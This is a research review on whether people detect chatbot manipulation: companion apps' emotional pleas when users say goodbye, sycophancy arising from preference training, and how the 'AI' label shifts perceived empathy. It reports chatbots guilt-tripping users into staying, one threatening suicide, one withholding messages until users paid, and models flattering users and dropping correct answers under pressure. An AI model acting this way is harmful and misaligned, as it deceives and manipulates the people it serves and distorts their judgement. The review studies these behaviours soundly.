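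People therefore recognise blatant emotional appeals and resent them. They notice milder ones when a researcher gives them a rating scale, but don't hold them against the app. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when a chatbot uses the hook, but his own data show that they detect it to some extent. They may well not think of manipulation until asked, but the experiments didn't test this, because nobody asked the people who stayed to talk to Jessie whether they felt manipulated.

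Suspicion does seem to affect how people respond. In the written exchanges, people who saw more manipulation in a reply tended to be more willing to punish the company, even when the reply was the hook. The study has apparently not yet appeared in a journal, but in an April 2026 summary De Freitas and colleagues add that curiosity was less effective at keeping people engaged if they perceived an intent to manipulate.

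The main weakness of the perception study is that it didn't show anyone a sincere emotional farewell, such as a companion saying "I enjoyed this, sleep well" because it had assessed the conversation favourably, and then letting the user go. If people had rated that as manipulative too, their high ratings for the plea of need would show only that they distrust emotion from a chatbot. The neutral reply was also rather curt and left people fairly inclined to quit (46 out of 100), which may have hidden some mild resentment of the hook. In addition, "I want to say one more thing" is deceptive only if the chatbot has nothing further to tell the user.

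Some participants reacted to the chatbot, Jessie, without being asked. One posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit, and others called Jessie "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to former partners. They evidently recognised behaviour they knew from people, but that doesn't mean they worked out why a chatbot does it.

People also recognise blatant tactics more often than mild ones in general-purpose chatbots. For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 people compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of 11 situations and said whether either felt manipulative. Thirty-one recognised manipulation when a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old, but only 19 did when an assistant padded its answer to a simple coding question. Flattery was about as hard to spot as padding. The paper reports an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, but also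 reports that people recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics on average, which would be 68%. The examples differ in much more than how obvious the manipulation is, since nearly anyone would object to the princess's behaviour whether or not they thought she had a hidden aim.

### What long-term users believe

Participants in the experiment with Jessie had known her for at most 15 minutes. In an earlier study, De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, according to the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025). Those users have much more reason than the participants to care whether a companion's "I need you" is true.

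For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Some used companion apps, and others used assistants such as ChatGPT. The chatbots' emotional appeals often worked. A woman who had decided to delete Replika said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When a man told his companion he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

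Several of these users had considered the commercial explanation but still believed the emotional one. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. She thought his unprompted messages "may partly be the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". But she also thought he might need her company more than she needed his, because he could only feel alive while they talked.

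Another woman described how her companion would block her during arguments until she won him back. Winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. She could see that the arguments made money for the app. Yet when he told her he would find her if he ever came into the real world, she concluded that "he probably really did love me".

People can hold both beliefs by treating the companion and the company as separate parties. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed about 800 Reddit posts, mostly by people whose relationship with a companion had ended or changed, and found this was common. One user described the same companion continuing on a new platform: "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid". Another accused the company of tearing a companion apart "piece by piece". A third discussed a memory upgrade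 with a companion and felt that she wanted it "for her own sake—not just mine".

Someone who thinks this way can distrust the company completely and still trust the companion. If the app sends a message pleading with them to stay, they may not connect it with the company's interest in keeping them. Not every user separates the companion from the company, and people who write about losing a companion are probably more attached than most.

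Users can also notice the effects of a chatbot's instructions but attribute them to its personality. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people talked for a month with a chatbot called Day. In one mode, it had hidden instructions to get bored and change the subject. "Well I'm bored talking about heavy stuff now honestly", it told one participant. People described this mode as spontaneous and having "a mind of its own". In the other mode, Day had instructions to keep pursuing a topic, and people found it "pushy". Day also claimed to be human, which companion apps normally don't do.

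Only a minority of heavy users say that AI already has feelings. *Digital Companionship* (2025) surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users who spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Among the Replika users, 27.7% believed that some AI is already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, compared with 8.9% of the ChatGPT users. This doesn't show that using Replika caused this belief, because the Replika users were more inclined to see human qualities in machines generally and may have chosen a companion app for that reason. It also doesn't show how many of them trust their companion's affection, because the survey asked about AI in general, and a sentient companion could still lie about being in love.

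Lonely users have a motive to believe that their companion has feelings, whatever the evidence. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that it is easier to feel loved by a chatbot if one thinks it has feelings. The experiments with strangers may therefore overestimate how readily attached users recognise a plea as manipulative. But attached users have far more conversations to compare, and might notice that the plea comes every time they say goodbye. No study seems to have tested which effect matters more.

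An appeal can also move people who don't believe in it. A man in a relationship with ChatGPT told Chen and Hiniker that both he and his companion knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". He was deeply moved when she said she wished she could cook for him. Michal Luria, who studies manipulative chatbot design, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to an AI, but that knowing doesn't change how their brains respond. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) likewise found members of a Reddit community describing real feelings for companions they knew were artificial. However, the community forbids discussion of AI sentience, so we can't tell from its posts how many members privately believe in it.

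In the most extreme case Chen and Hiniker report, a Character.ai companion threatened to kill himself if the woman using the app left. She knew he wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Chen and Hiniker treat it as an example of design meant to keep users from leaving. But another user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may simply have been part of the role.

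## Can people tell flattery from honest approval?

People generally recognise a flattering style, but they are much worse at judging whether they deserve a chatbot's approval. They also have less reason to question approval than to question a companion app's plea to stay. The plea gets in the way of what they want to do, whereas approval is pleasant and often comes with help they asked for.

A sycophantic chatbot may call a business plan brilliant, or it may simply not mention the flaw in it.

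### How training produces flattery

A chatbot can learn to flatter without anyone planning it. Developers typically show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. As with Meta's heart emojis, a second model learns to predict what people will like, and training rewards the chatbot for answers this model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

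According to Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found evidence in 2023 that people's recorded preferences could favour an agreeable answer even when it was no more truthful. They also found that chatbots abandoned correct answers when users challenged them.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, and the chatbot was originally equally likely to write either. In a standard form of this training, the chatbot gains from a higher score but pays a penalty, with weight *β*, for drifting from its original behaviour. The best policy then has these odds of giving the agreeable answer:

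$$\frac{P(\text{agreeable})}{P(\text{blunt})}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With *β* = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives the agreeable answer 98% of the time, although people preferred it only 60% of the time. Real training is more complicated and rewards other things too, but it also shifts the chatbot toward the agreeable answer.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. OpenAI had meant the update to make the model more intuitive. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

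Newer models still flatter users. Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. They gave the model no special instructions. When the user said "I really like" the work, the feedback was more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. When the user said "I really dislike" it, the feedback was more positive in 2.2% of them. The work was the same each time, so the praise can't have reflected only the model's assessment of it.

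The same model judged 1,591 personal conflicts, each described once from each side. In 24.6% of them, it told both parties they were not at fault. Each party would have seen only the verdict in their own favour.

Models vary in how sycophantic they are. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), ten models responded to 20 real conflicts and then rated the responses for sycophancy on a seven-point scale. Responses from GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 averaged above 4.3, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. No people rated the responses, and some models rated more strictly than others.

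### How approval changes people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The study began by measuring how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do.

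In the main result, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points rather than a ratio. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* explains that the figure combines general requests for advice with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Human advisers affirmed the user in 39% of the advice requests, and the models did so about 48 points more often. The researchers chose only Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate there was zero by design. The models affirmed the user in 51% of those posts. In a third set of prompts, which described harmful acts such as forging a signature, the models affirmed the user 47% of the time.

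Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that, for advice requests and harmful acts, they counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. This excluded most replies, leaving 885 of 3,027 replies to advice requests for the typical model. When they counted in other ways, nearly all the models still approved more often than people did. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the models were older than those Yu and Rau compared.

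In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves, and the average of these ratings measured their willingness to repair the conflict. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic chatbot.

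| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the reply | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.61 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.68 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.45 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people already had a view of what had happened. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after the disapproving replies but only 50% after the approving ones.

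These experiments compare approval with disapproval, not with a neutral reply. In the live conversations, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap may come from that chatbot making people more contrite. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

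The moral trust scale comes closest to measuring perceived sincerity, because it includes whether the chatbot "is truthful" and "is genuine". Participants gave the flatterer higher scores, but the scale also includes whether the chatbot is considerate and has goodwill. Someone who doubted an approving chatbot's honesty could still rate it highly on those items.

### Do people know when a chatbot is flattering them?

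Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the *Science* study, told Stanford University that "users are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways". He said they don't realise that this makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. But the same article reports that participants called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots objective equally often, and suggests that they couldn't tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable.

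The evidence for the second claim is thin because it comes from participants' written comments, not a rating scale. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o look for comments that called the chatbot objective, fair or unbiased. It found them in 7% of comments about the sycophantic version and 8% of comments about the other. More than nine in ten comments didn't mention objectivity, so the result is little evidence of what most participants noticed. But some did mistake flattery for fairness, which may matter because, in the experiment that asked people to rate the adviser's objectivity, those who thought it more objective were more strongly influenced by its approval.

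When researchers ask people directly about a chatbot's style, they answer accurately. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 586 people across two studies each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. On a five-point scale of sycophancy, the flatterer averaged 4.09 and the challenger 2.70 in the first study, and 3.94 and 2.92 in the second, gaps of 2.32 and 1.57 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, sorting conversations by whether they scored above or below the midpoint between the two averages would correctly identify the chatbot's style about 88% of the time in the first study and 78% in the second.

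That is far better than the usual 54% for detecting lies, but the task was much easier. Readers rated whether the chatbot "disagreed with A's points" or "showed excessive flattery", which they could judge from the words alone. They didn't rate whether it meant its praise. Rehani and colleagues originally included questions about sincerity but dropped them because the answers were inconsistently related to the rest of the scale and caused statistical problems. Readers apparently didn't treat sincerity as simply the opposite of flattery.

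Distance from the conversation can't fully explain this success, because people also recognise the style of a chatbot that is advising them. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot over three weeks. At the end, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched the three intended styles. But people can notice that a chatbot always takes their side and still believe they are right.

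Many of the dilemmas involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so constant support was often undeserved. Even so, participants with the sycophantic chatbot didn't appear to tire of its flattery. They felt more understood than the other participants from the start, and the feeling grew over 12 conversations.

People can miss sycophancy even after using both a sycophantic chatbot and a similar one that isn't sycophantic. Bo and colleagues asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty models, using a different chatbot for each. The researchers designed one chatbot to support students' mistaken ideas and the other to correct them, but both to behave similarly when the student had made no mistake. Students did worse with the sycophantic chatbot, yet rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% didn't notice the sycophancy.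 The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because a student had to know that an insight was wrong to recognise "your insight is well-founded" as flattery.

Most of the conflict between these findings therefore comes from differences in what people were judging. People can describe a chatbot's manner, and many know that chatbots tend to flatter. But they can't tell from either whether a particular compliment is deserved, because an honest chatbot would also praise good work. For that, they need an independent idea of how good the work is, and people often ask a chatbot for feedback because they don't have one.

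### Four versions of the same chatbot

Naveed and Fain tested whether people prefer a more sycophantic chatbot, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to put accuracy first and disagree respectfully when appropriate. The soft sycophant validated users but could raise concerns gently, and the hard sycophant had to agree even at the expense of the facts. The ordinary version had no added instructions about its manner.

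In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions and rated that version on five-point scales. The table also shows results from two tests without human participants. In the accuracy test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In the other test, the model received both sides of the same conflict.

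| Version | Correct after pressure | Told both sides they weren't at fault | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft sycophant | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard sycophant | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions scored 53% to 54% on a general-knowledge test without pressure. They differed in how easily they gave in to pressure. Yet people found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26).

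The hard sycophant gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure, but its ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly from the ordinary version's. The reported ratings don't include one for flattery, so we can't tell whether participants didn't notice how readily it agreed or didn't mind. They discussed policy questions that had no correct answers, so they never saw it abandon a fact. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version, but they lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one.

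In the other study, 198 people each wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. Quality improved by 0.34 points out of 5 with the objective version and 0.24 with the hard sycophant. The researchers found no significant difference between the versions after allowing for the quality of the first drafts. The emails were short complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, so honest criticism may have had little to improve.

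People also tend to choose the flattering chatbot when they can compare. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and pick one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Some of those who chose the sycophantic chatbot may have recognised the flattery and liked it anyway.

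### Does a warm tone hide flattery or expose it?

Warmth and agreement often go together in chatbots. Rehani and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, especially with users who expressed vulnerability. Users might therefore reasonably treat a gushing tone as a warning, but a chatbot can also agree too readily in a cool, professional voice, which people seem to trust more.

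In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept to a balanced view, and that either paid compliments or stayed neutral in tone. Moving towards the user's opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust when it paid compliments, but made it seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral. The shift was equally opportunistic in both cases, but people became suspicious only when it came with compliments.

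Before the experiment, Sun and Wang suggested that the two might interact because one friendly signal may pass as sincere, while several together can make people suspect a motive. Their results fit this explanation but come from conversations about a single topic.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the experiment that varied tone. The sycophantic reply's advantage in moral trust was 0.57 points smaller when the tone was warm and humanlike, a difference that was only just statistically significant. If the 0.61 in the table is the advantage with a neutral tone, which would fit the percentages in the paper, the advantage almost vanished with a warm one. But people became just as convinced that they were right, and just as reluctant to make amends, with either tone.

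The chatbots in that study rarely told users outright that they were "right". One user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years telling a girlfriend they were unemployed when they weren't. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply sounds like analysis, so someone watching for compliments could easily miss that it excuses the lie.

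Readers' reactions in two studies by Rehani and colleagues support the same conclusion. Readers trusted a chatbot less when it seemed to fawn more (correlations of −.26 and −.34) and trusted it more when it seemed more enthusiastic (.24 and .25). Trust had almost no relation to how uncritically the chatbot agreed (−.01 and .02), although uncritical agreement is the part of sycophancy most likely to mislead someone.

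People tend to trust critical replies and strong praise less than replies in between, which helps to explain why some studies find that people trust flatterers and others find that they don't. Yu and Rau showed about 1,000 people replies to conflicts, with the replies ranging across five levels from critical to effusive. People rated the more approving replies as more sycophantic, with an especially large increase between polite support and strong praise. They trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies most, and their trust fell when the praise became strong. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with outright disapproval, which people also tend to distrust, so the comparison favored the flatterer.

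Yu and Rau found that when people described conflicts in personal relationships, the most effusive replies seemed warmer than merely sycophantic ones. People upset about a partner or friend may take a reply as comfort when a similar reply would sound like flattery at work.

### How users try to catch it

Reddit users have worked out their own ways of spotting flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. They searched for words related to flattery, so the users they found had already thought about the problem. The study describes what these users say they do, but it doesn't measure how often they are right.

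Many users look for stock phrases, such as an opening line that calls the question excellent. Such phrases show a habit, but the praise may still be true. Other users submit ideas they know are bad. One user tried this with flawed business proposals and found that ChatGPT supported them all.

Testing with bad ideas is a better method, because praise carries information only if the chatbot sometimes withholds it. Suppose half of a user's plans are good. If the chatbot praises a share *g* of the good plans and a share *b* of the bad ones, the chance that a plan it praises is good is

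$$\frac{g}{g+b}$$

If a chatbot praises 95% of good plans and 85% of bad ones, its praise raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to only 53%. If it praised 20% of the bad ones, the chance would be 83%. A user can estimate how often the chatbot praises bad plans by submitting some. The estimate may be too low, because a chatbot that rejects an absurd plan might still praise a mediocre one.

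Users also ask another chatbot the same question, or ask it again with a different slant to see whether the answer changes. A second chatbot is not a fully independent check, since all 11 models in the *Science* study approved of users more often than people did. Rewording the question works better if the user hides which answer they want. One user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of a food instead of asking whether it had made them ill.

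Some users only recognised the flattery in hindsight. One had felt certain, because of ChatGPT's encouragement, that a project would succeed, then learned that the chatbot encouraged everyone this way. The user gave up the project and no longer knew what to believe. Because the praise was indiscriminate, it was no evidence of whether the project was good or bad.

Some users welcome the flattery. By a rough word count, about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about it, and about 9% expressed serious concerns. Some said that constant validation had helped them through trauma or isolation, and they valued it even though they recognised it as flattery.

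One user pretended to be someone else to see how ChatGPT would respond, and benchmark results from Naveed and Fain suggest that hiding authorship is worthwhile. When a user said "I wrote" the work, the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini gave more positive feedback in 79.5% of the comparisons that showed a difference. When the user said "I did not write" it, the figure fell to 45.6%, close to an even split. Pretending to dislike the work is less useful, because the chatbot then almost always becomes more negative and so agrees with an opinion the user doesn't hold.

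## Do people judge the emotion itself or the label "AI"?

People judge both the emotion and the label. They rate the same warm reply as less caring if they think a machine wrote it, but the wording often affects their ratings more than the label does. A user who doubts a chatbot's warmth only because it comes from an AI will doubt sincere and strategic displays equally.

### Identical replies with different labels

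Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how the label affects people's judgments in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the basic version, participants described a recent emotional experience and read a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the half of participants who believed a person had written theirs found the replies more empathic and supportive. The gap in the first study was 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a newer model and 272 people and found a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. The replies labelled as AI still averaged more than 8 out of 10 for empathy.

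The label matters most for the parts of empathy that involve feeling something. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that showed understanding of the participant's emotions got almost the same ratings whether they were labeled as AI or human. Replies that expressed shared emotion or care got higher ratings when people thought a human had written them. This makes sense because readers can tell from the words whether the writer understood their problem, but not whether the writer cares.

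Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, also varied who had really written the reply. Each of 1,454 people read a patient's question from an online forum and a reply by either a physician or ChatGPT. The researchers told them, sometimes falsely, who had written the reply. The table shows average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5.

| Real author | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
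|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot label lowered ratings of ChatGPT's answers by 0.35 points and of the physicians' answers by 0.25, a difference that could easily be chance. ChatGPT's answers scored about a point higher than the physicians' under either label. The researchers kept only people who correctly remembered the supposed author, which left 978 who were told "physician" and 476 who were told "chatbot". Many of the people originally told "chatbot" had presumably not taken in the label, so its effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

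*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found less evidence that the label matters. The researchers showed people relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no significant difference to any rating, although all eight averages were lower under the AI label than under the human one. In the second, with 500 people, the label was repeated on every page. The AI label then lowered ratings of the advice's quality and of whether its author seemed to share the reader's emotions (3.08 out of 5, against 3.41 under the human label). It had no significant effect on ratings of understanding or concern, though the result for concern narrowly missed the study's stricter-than-usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.012). The researchers' conclusion that wording matters more than the label is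 well supported, but the experiments don't show that the label is unimportant.

### Feeling close to a partner labelled "AI"

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations instead of single replies. For about 15 minutes, 492 students in Germany took turns with a partner answering either small-talk questions or emotional ones, such as what their most treasured memory was. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, some from real students and others from Google's PaLM 2, an older language model that played fictional students. Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

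When all participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students after emotional conversations (4.48 against 3.85, or about 0.36 standard deviations). After small talk, they felt slightly closer to the students, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's emotional answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, which may explain its advantage. However, the comparison uses answers from only six students and six AI characters, so a few reserved students could have lowered the students' average.

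The researchers told other participants that their partner was an AI, which was true for only about half of them. In emotional conversations, this label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about 0.24 standard deviations. People felt less close even to real students describing real memories. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which overstates the results, since the AI's advantage did not differ significantly between the two labels (*p* = 0.155).

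People also wrote less when they thought they were talking to a machine, an average of 182 words instead of 198. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that these participants were less motivated, and that this reduced closeness. People who wrote more felt closer, but the correlation was only .26. Even if writing more causes closeness, the shorter answers would explain only about a quarter of the drop in closeness. The effect might be larger in a real conversation, where a chatbot that gets shorter messages has less to respond to.

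### Cheerful service bots

Customers also respond differently to the same cheerful words when they come from a chatbot rather than a person. McGill University's *Bots with feelings* describes three experiments that Han, Yin and Zhang ran in 2019 and 2020. In the first, participants worked with a human or AI service agent to resolve an imaginary problem. The agent wrote either "I am delighted to handle your request today!" or "I am handling your request today." Positive emotion raised satisfaction when it came from a human but was less effective from an AI.

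Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) reports that whether cheerfulness helped or hurt depended on the kind of relationship customers expected with the agent. The researchers think a cheerful agent, human or chatbot, can make customers more cheerful, but people don't expect a chatbot to have feelings, and their reaction to this mismatch can cancel the benefit. Customers' expectations may have changed since ChatGPT appeared.

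Service workers often show delight strategically too, because their employers want them to sound cheerful. Customers who respond better to delight from a person than from a chatbot are therefore not separating strategic displays from sincere ones.

### When a person lets AI write the message

The largest penalty for using AI is that human senders seem less sincere. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application. ChatGPT had written all the emails. They told some participants that Alex had written the message alone, others that AI had written all of it, and others that either was possible. They told a fourth group nothing about who wrote it. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and authenticity.

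On a scale where 0 was the average, Alex scored 0.39 as the sole writer and −0.94 when AI had written the email, a gap of 1.69 standard deviations. People who got no information gave Alex 0.43, so they apparently didn't suspect AI, even though 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

Those who knew that either was possible gave Alex 0.13. If they averaged the two impressions according to how likely they thought each was, the probability they gave to AI was

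$$\frac{0.39-0.13}{0.39-(-0.94)}\approx 0.20$$

So even after the researchers had raised the possibility, people thought that Alex had probably written the email.

*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment, with 654 people, that found the same pattern with other messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. When participants knew AI had written a message, they thought the sender had made less effort and the words reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These two judgements accounted for the whole penalty. According to The Conversation, people across both experiments called such senders "lazy" and "insincere", and those who often used AI themselves were no more likely to suspect it in others.

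The scenarios were imaginary, and people might be more suspicious if a job or a friendship were at stake. The size of the penalty also doesn't carry over to chatbots that speak for themselves. Alex seems insincere because a friend should make the effort to apologise in person, whereas a chatbot that apologises hasn't delegated the apology to anyone else. But the lack of suspicion fits Levine's theory that people don't consider deception until something prompts them to.

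### Can people recognise AI writing?

People who do look for signs of AI often look for the wrong ones. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a human or an older language model had written job, dating and holiday-rental profiles. In the main experiments, people were right only 50% to 52% of the time. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much.

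Participants associated a warm tone, the word "I" and stories about family with human writers, but first-person language and family topics were about equally common in human and AI profiles. They also took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although humans made more of them. Nonsense and repetition were better clues, and a rule based only on these would have been right 58.8% of the time.

The researchers then selected AI profiles that matched what people expect of human writing. Participants called these human 65.7% of the time, but said the same of only 51.7% of the profiles that humans had written. They therefore detected AI in 34.3% of the selected profiles and wrongly suspected it in 48.3% of the human ones:

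$$d' = z(0.343) - z(0.483) \approx -0.36$$

A negative sensitivity means people did worse than guessing. If training has made a model warm, people who take warmth as evidence of a human writer can easily mistake its writing for a human's.

Later studies mostly find that people are poor at telling AI-generated content from human-made content. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review that also covers images and voices, reports an average accuracy of 58% and finds that text is the hardest to judge. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people rated news texts by humans and by language models as almost equally likely to be machine-written (*d* = 0.04).

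Some experienced users are much better at recognizing AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific cues. Zhu and Molnar's frequent users may have had some of this skill but no reason to use it.

### Suspicion without discrimination

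People can't use the label "AI" to tell a chatbot's strategic displays from its sincere ones, because it applies to both. If a chatbot sends 50 strategic and 50 sincere warm messages, for example, a user might at first suspect 10 of each kind. After a reminder that the chatbot is a machine, the user might suspect 30 of each, which is more suspicion overall but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

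| | Strategic messages suspected | Sincere messages suspected | Accuracy | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reminder | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 0 |
| After the reminder | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50% | 0 |

The user now catches three times as many strategic messages, and may feel much harder to fool, but also wrongly doubts three times as many sincere ones, so sensitivity stays at zero.

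General suspicion can still make sense when most messages are strategic. If 80 of the 100 messages were strategic, the same change would raise the user's accuracy from 32% to 56%.

Real experiments show similar patterns. In Ruben and colleagues' study, the chatbot label lowered ratings for both authors' answers but barely changed the gap between them (1.07 points under the physician label and 0.97 under the chatbot label). That study compared two authors, not sincere and strategic replies, but it shows how a label can make readers more critical without making them better at telling the answers apart. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Köbis and Mossink in which warning people that AI might have written a text lowered their trust but didn't significantly improve detection. In *Can Humans Tell?*, after people had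 judged about 30 texts, they increasingly called texts fake and became less accurate.

The "AI" label does help people judge claims that can't be true of a machine. Readers who know that an AI wrote about its most treasured childhood memory can conclude that the memory is invented. But they can't tell from the label whether "I'm impressed by your poem" is sincere or strategic, because a machine's praise can be either.

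### Closeness despite the label

Believing that a partner is an AI doesn't stop people from growing close to it. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, closeness rose during the conversation by 1.03 points among people who thought their partner was an AI, compared with 1.21 among those who thought it was human. Closeness to the supposed AI rose even though it talked about its life as a student.

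People can also value empathy that they consider fake. Almost everyone interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described chatbots' empathy as "programmed", and one said that users could know this and still find the empathy comforting. A user in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with AI, said that a companion's empathy might not be genuine, but added, "I feel respected during our interactions".

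Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found a similar split in four studies. Participants chose between a caring response from a human and one from an AI, and always got the one they chose. They preferred humans, but when they chose the AI, they rated its responses as better, more effortful and more effective at making them feel heard. Those who chose the AI more often may have liked it more to begin with, which could explain some of the difference in ratings. Still, participants knew who had written each response, so they didn't need to mistake the AI for a person to feel heard.

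## Does seeing the motive protect people from persuasion?

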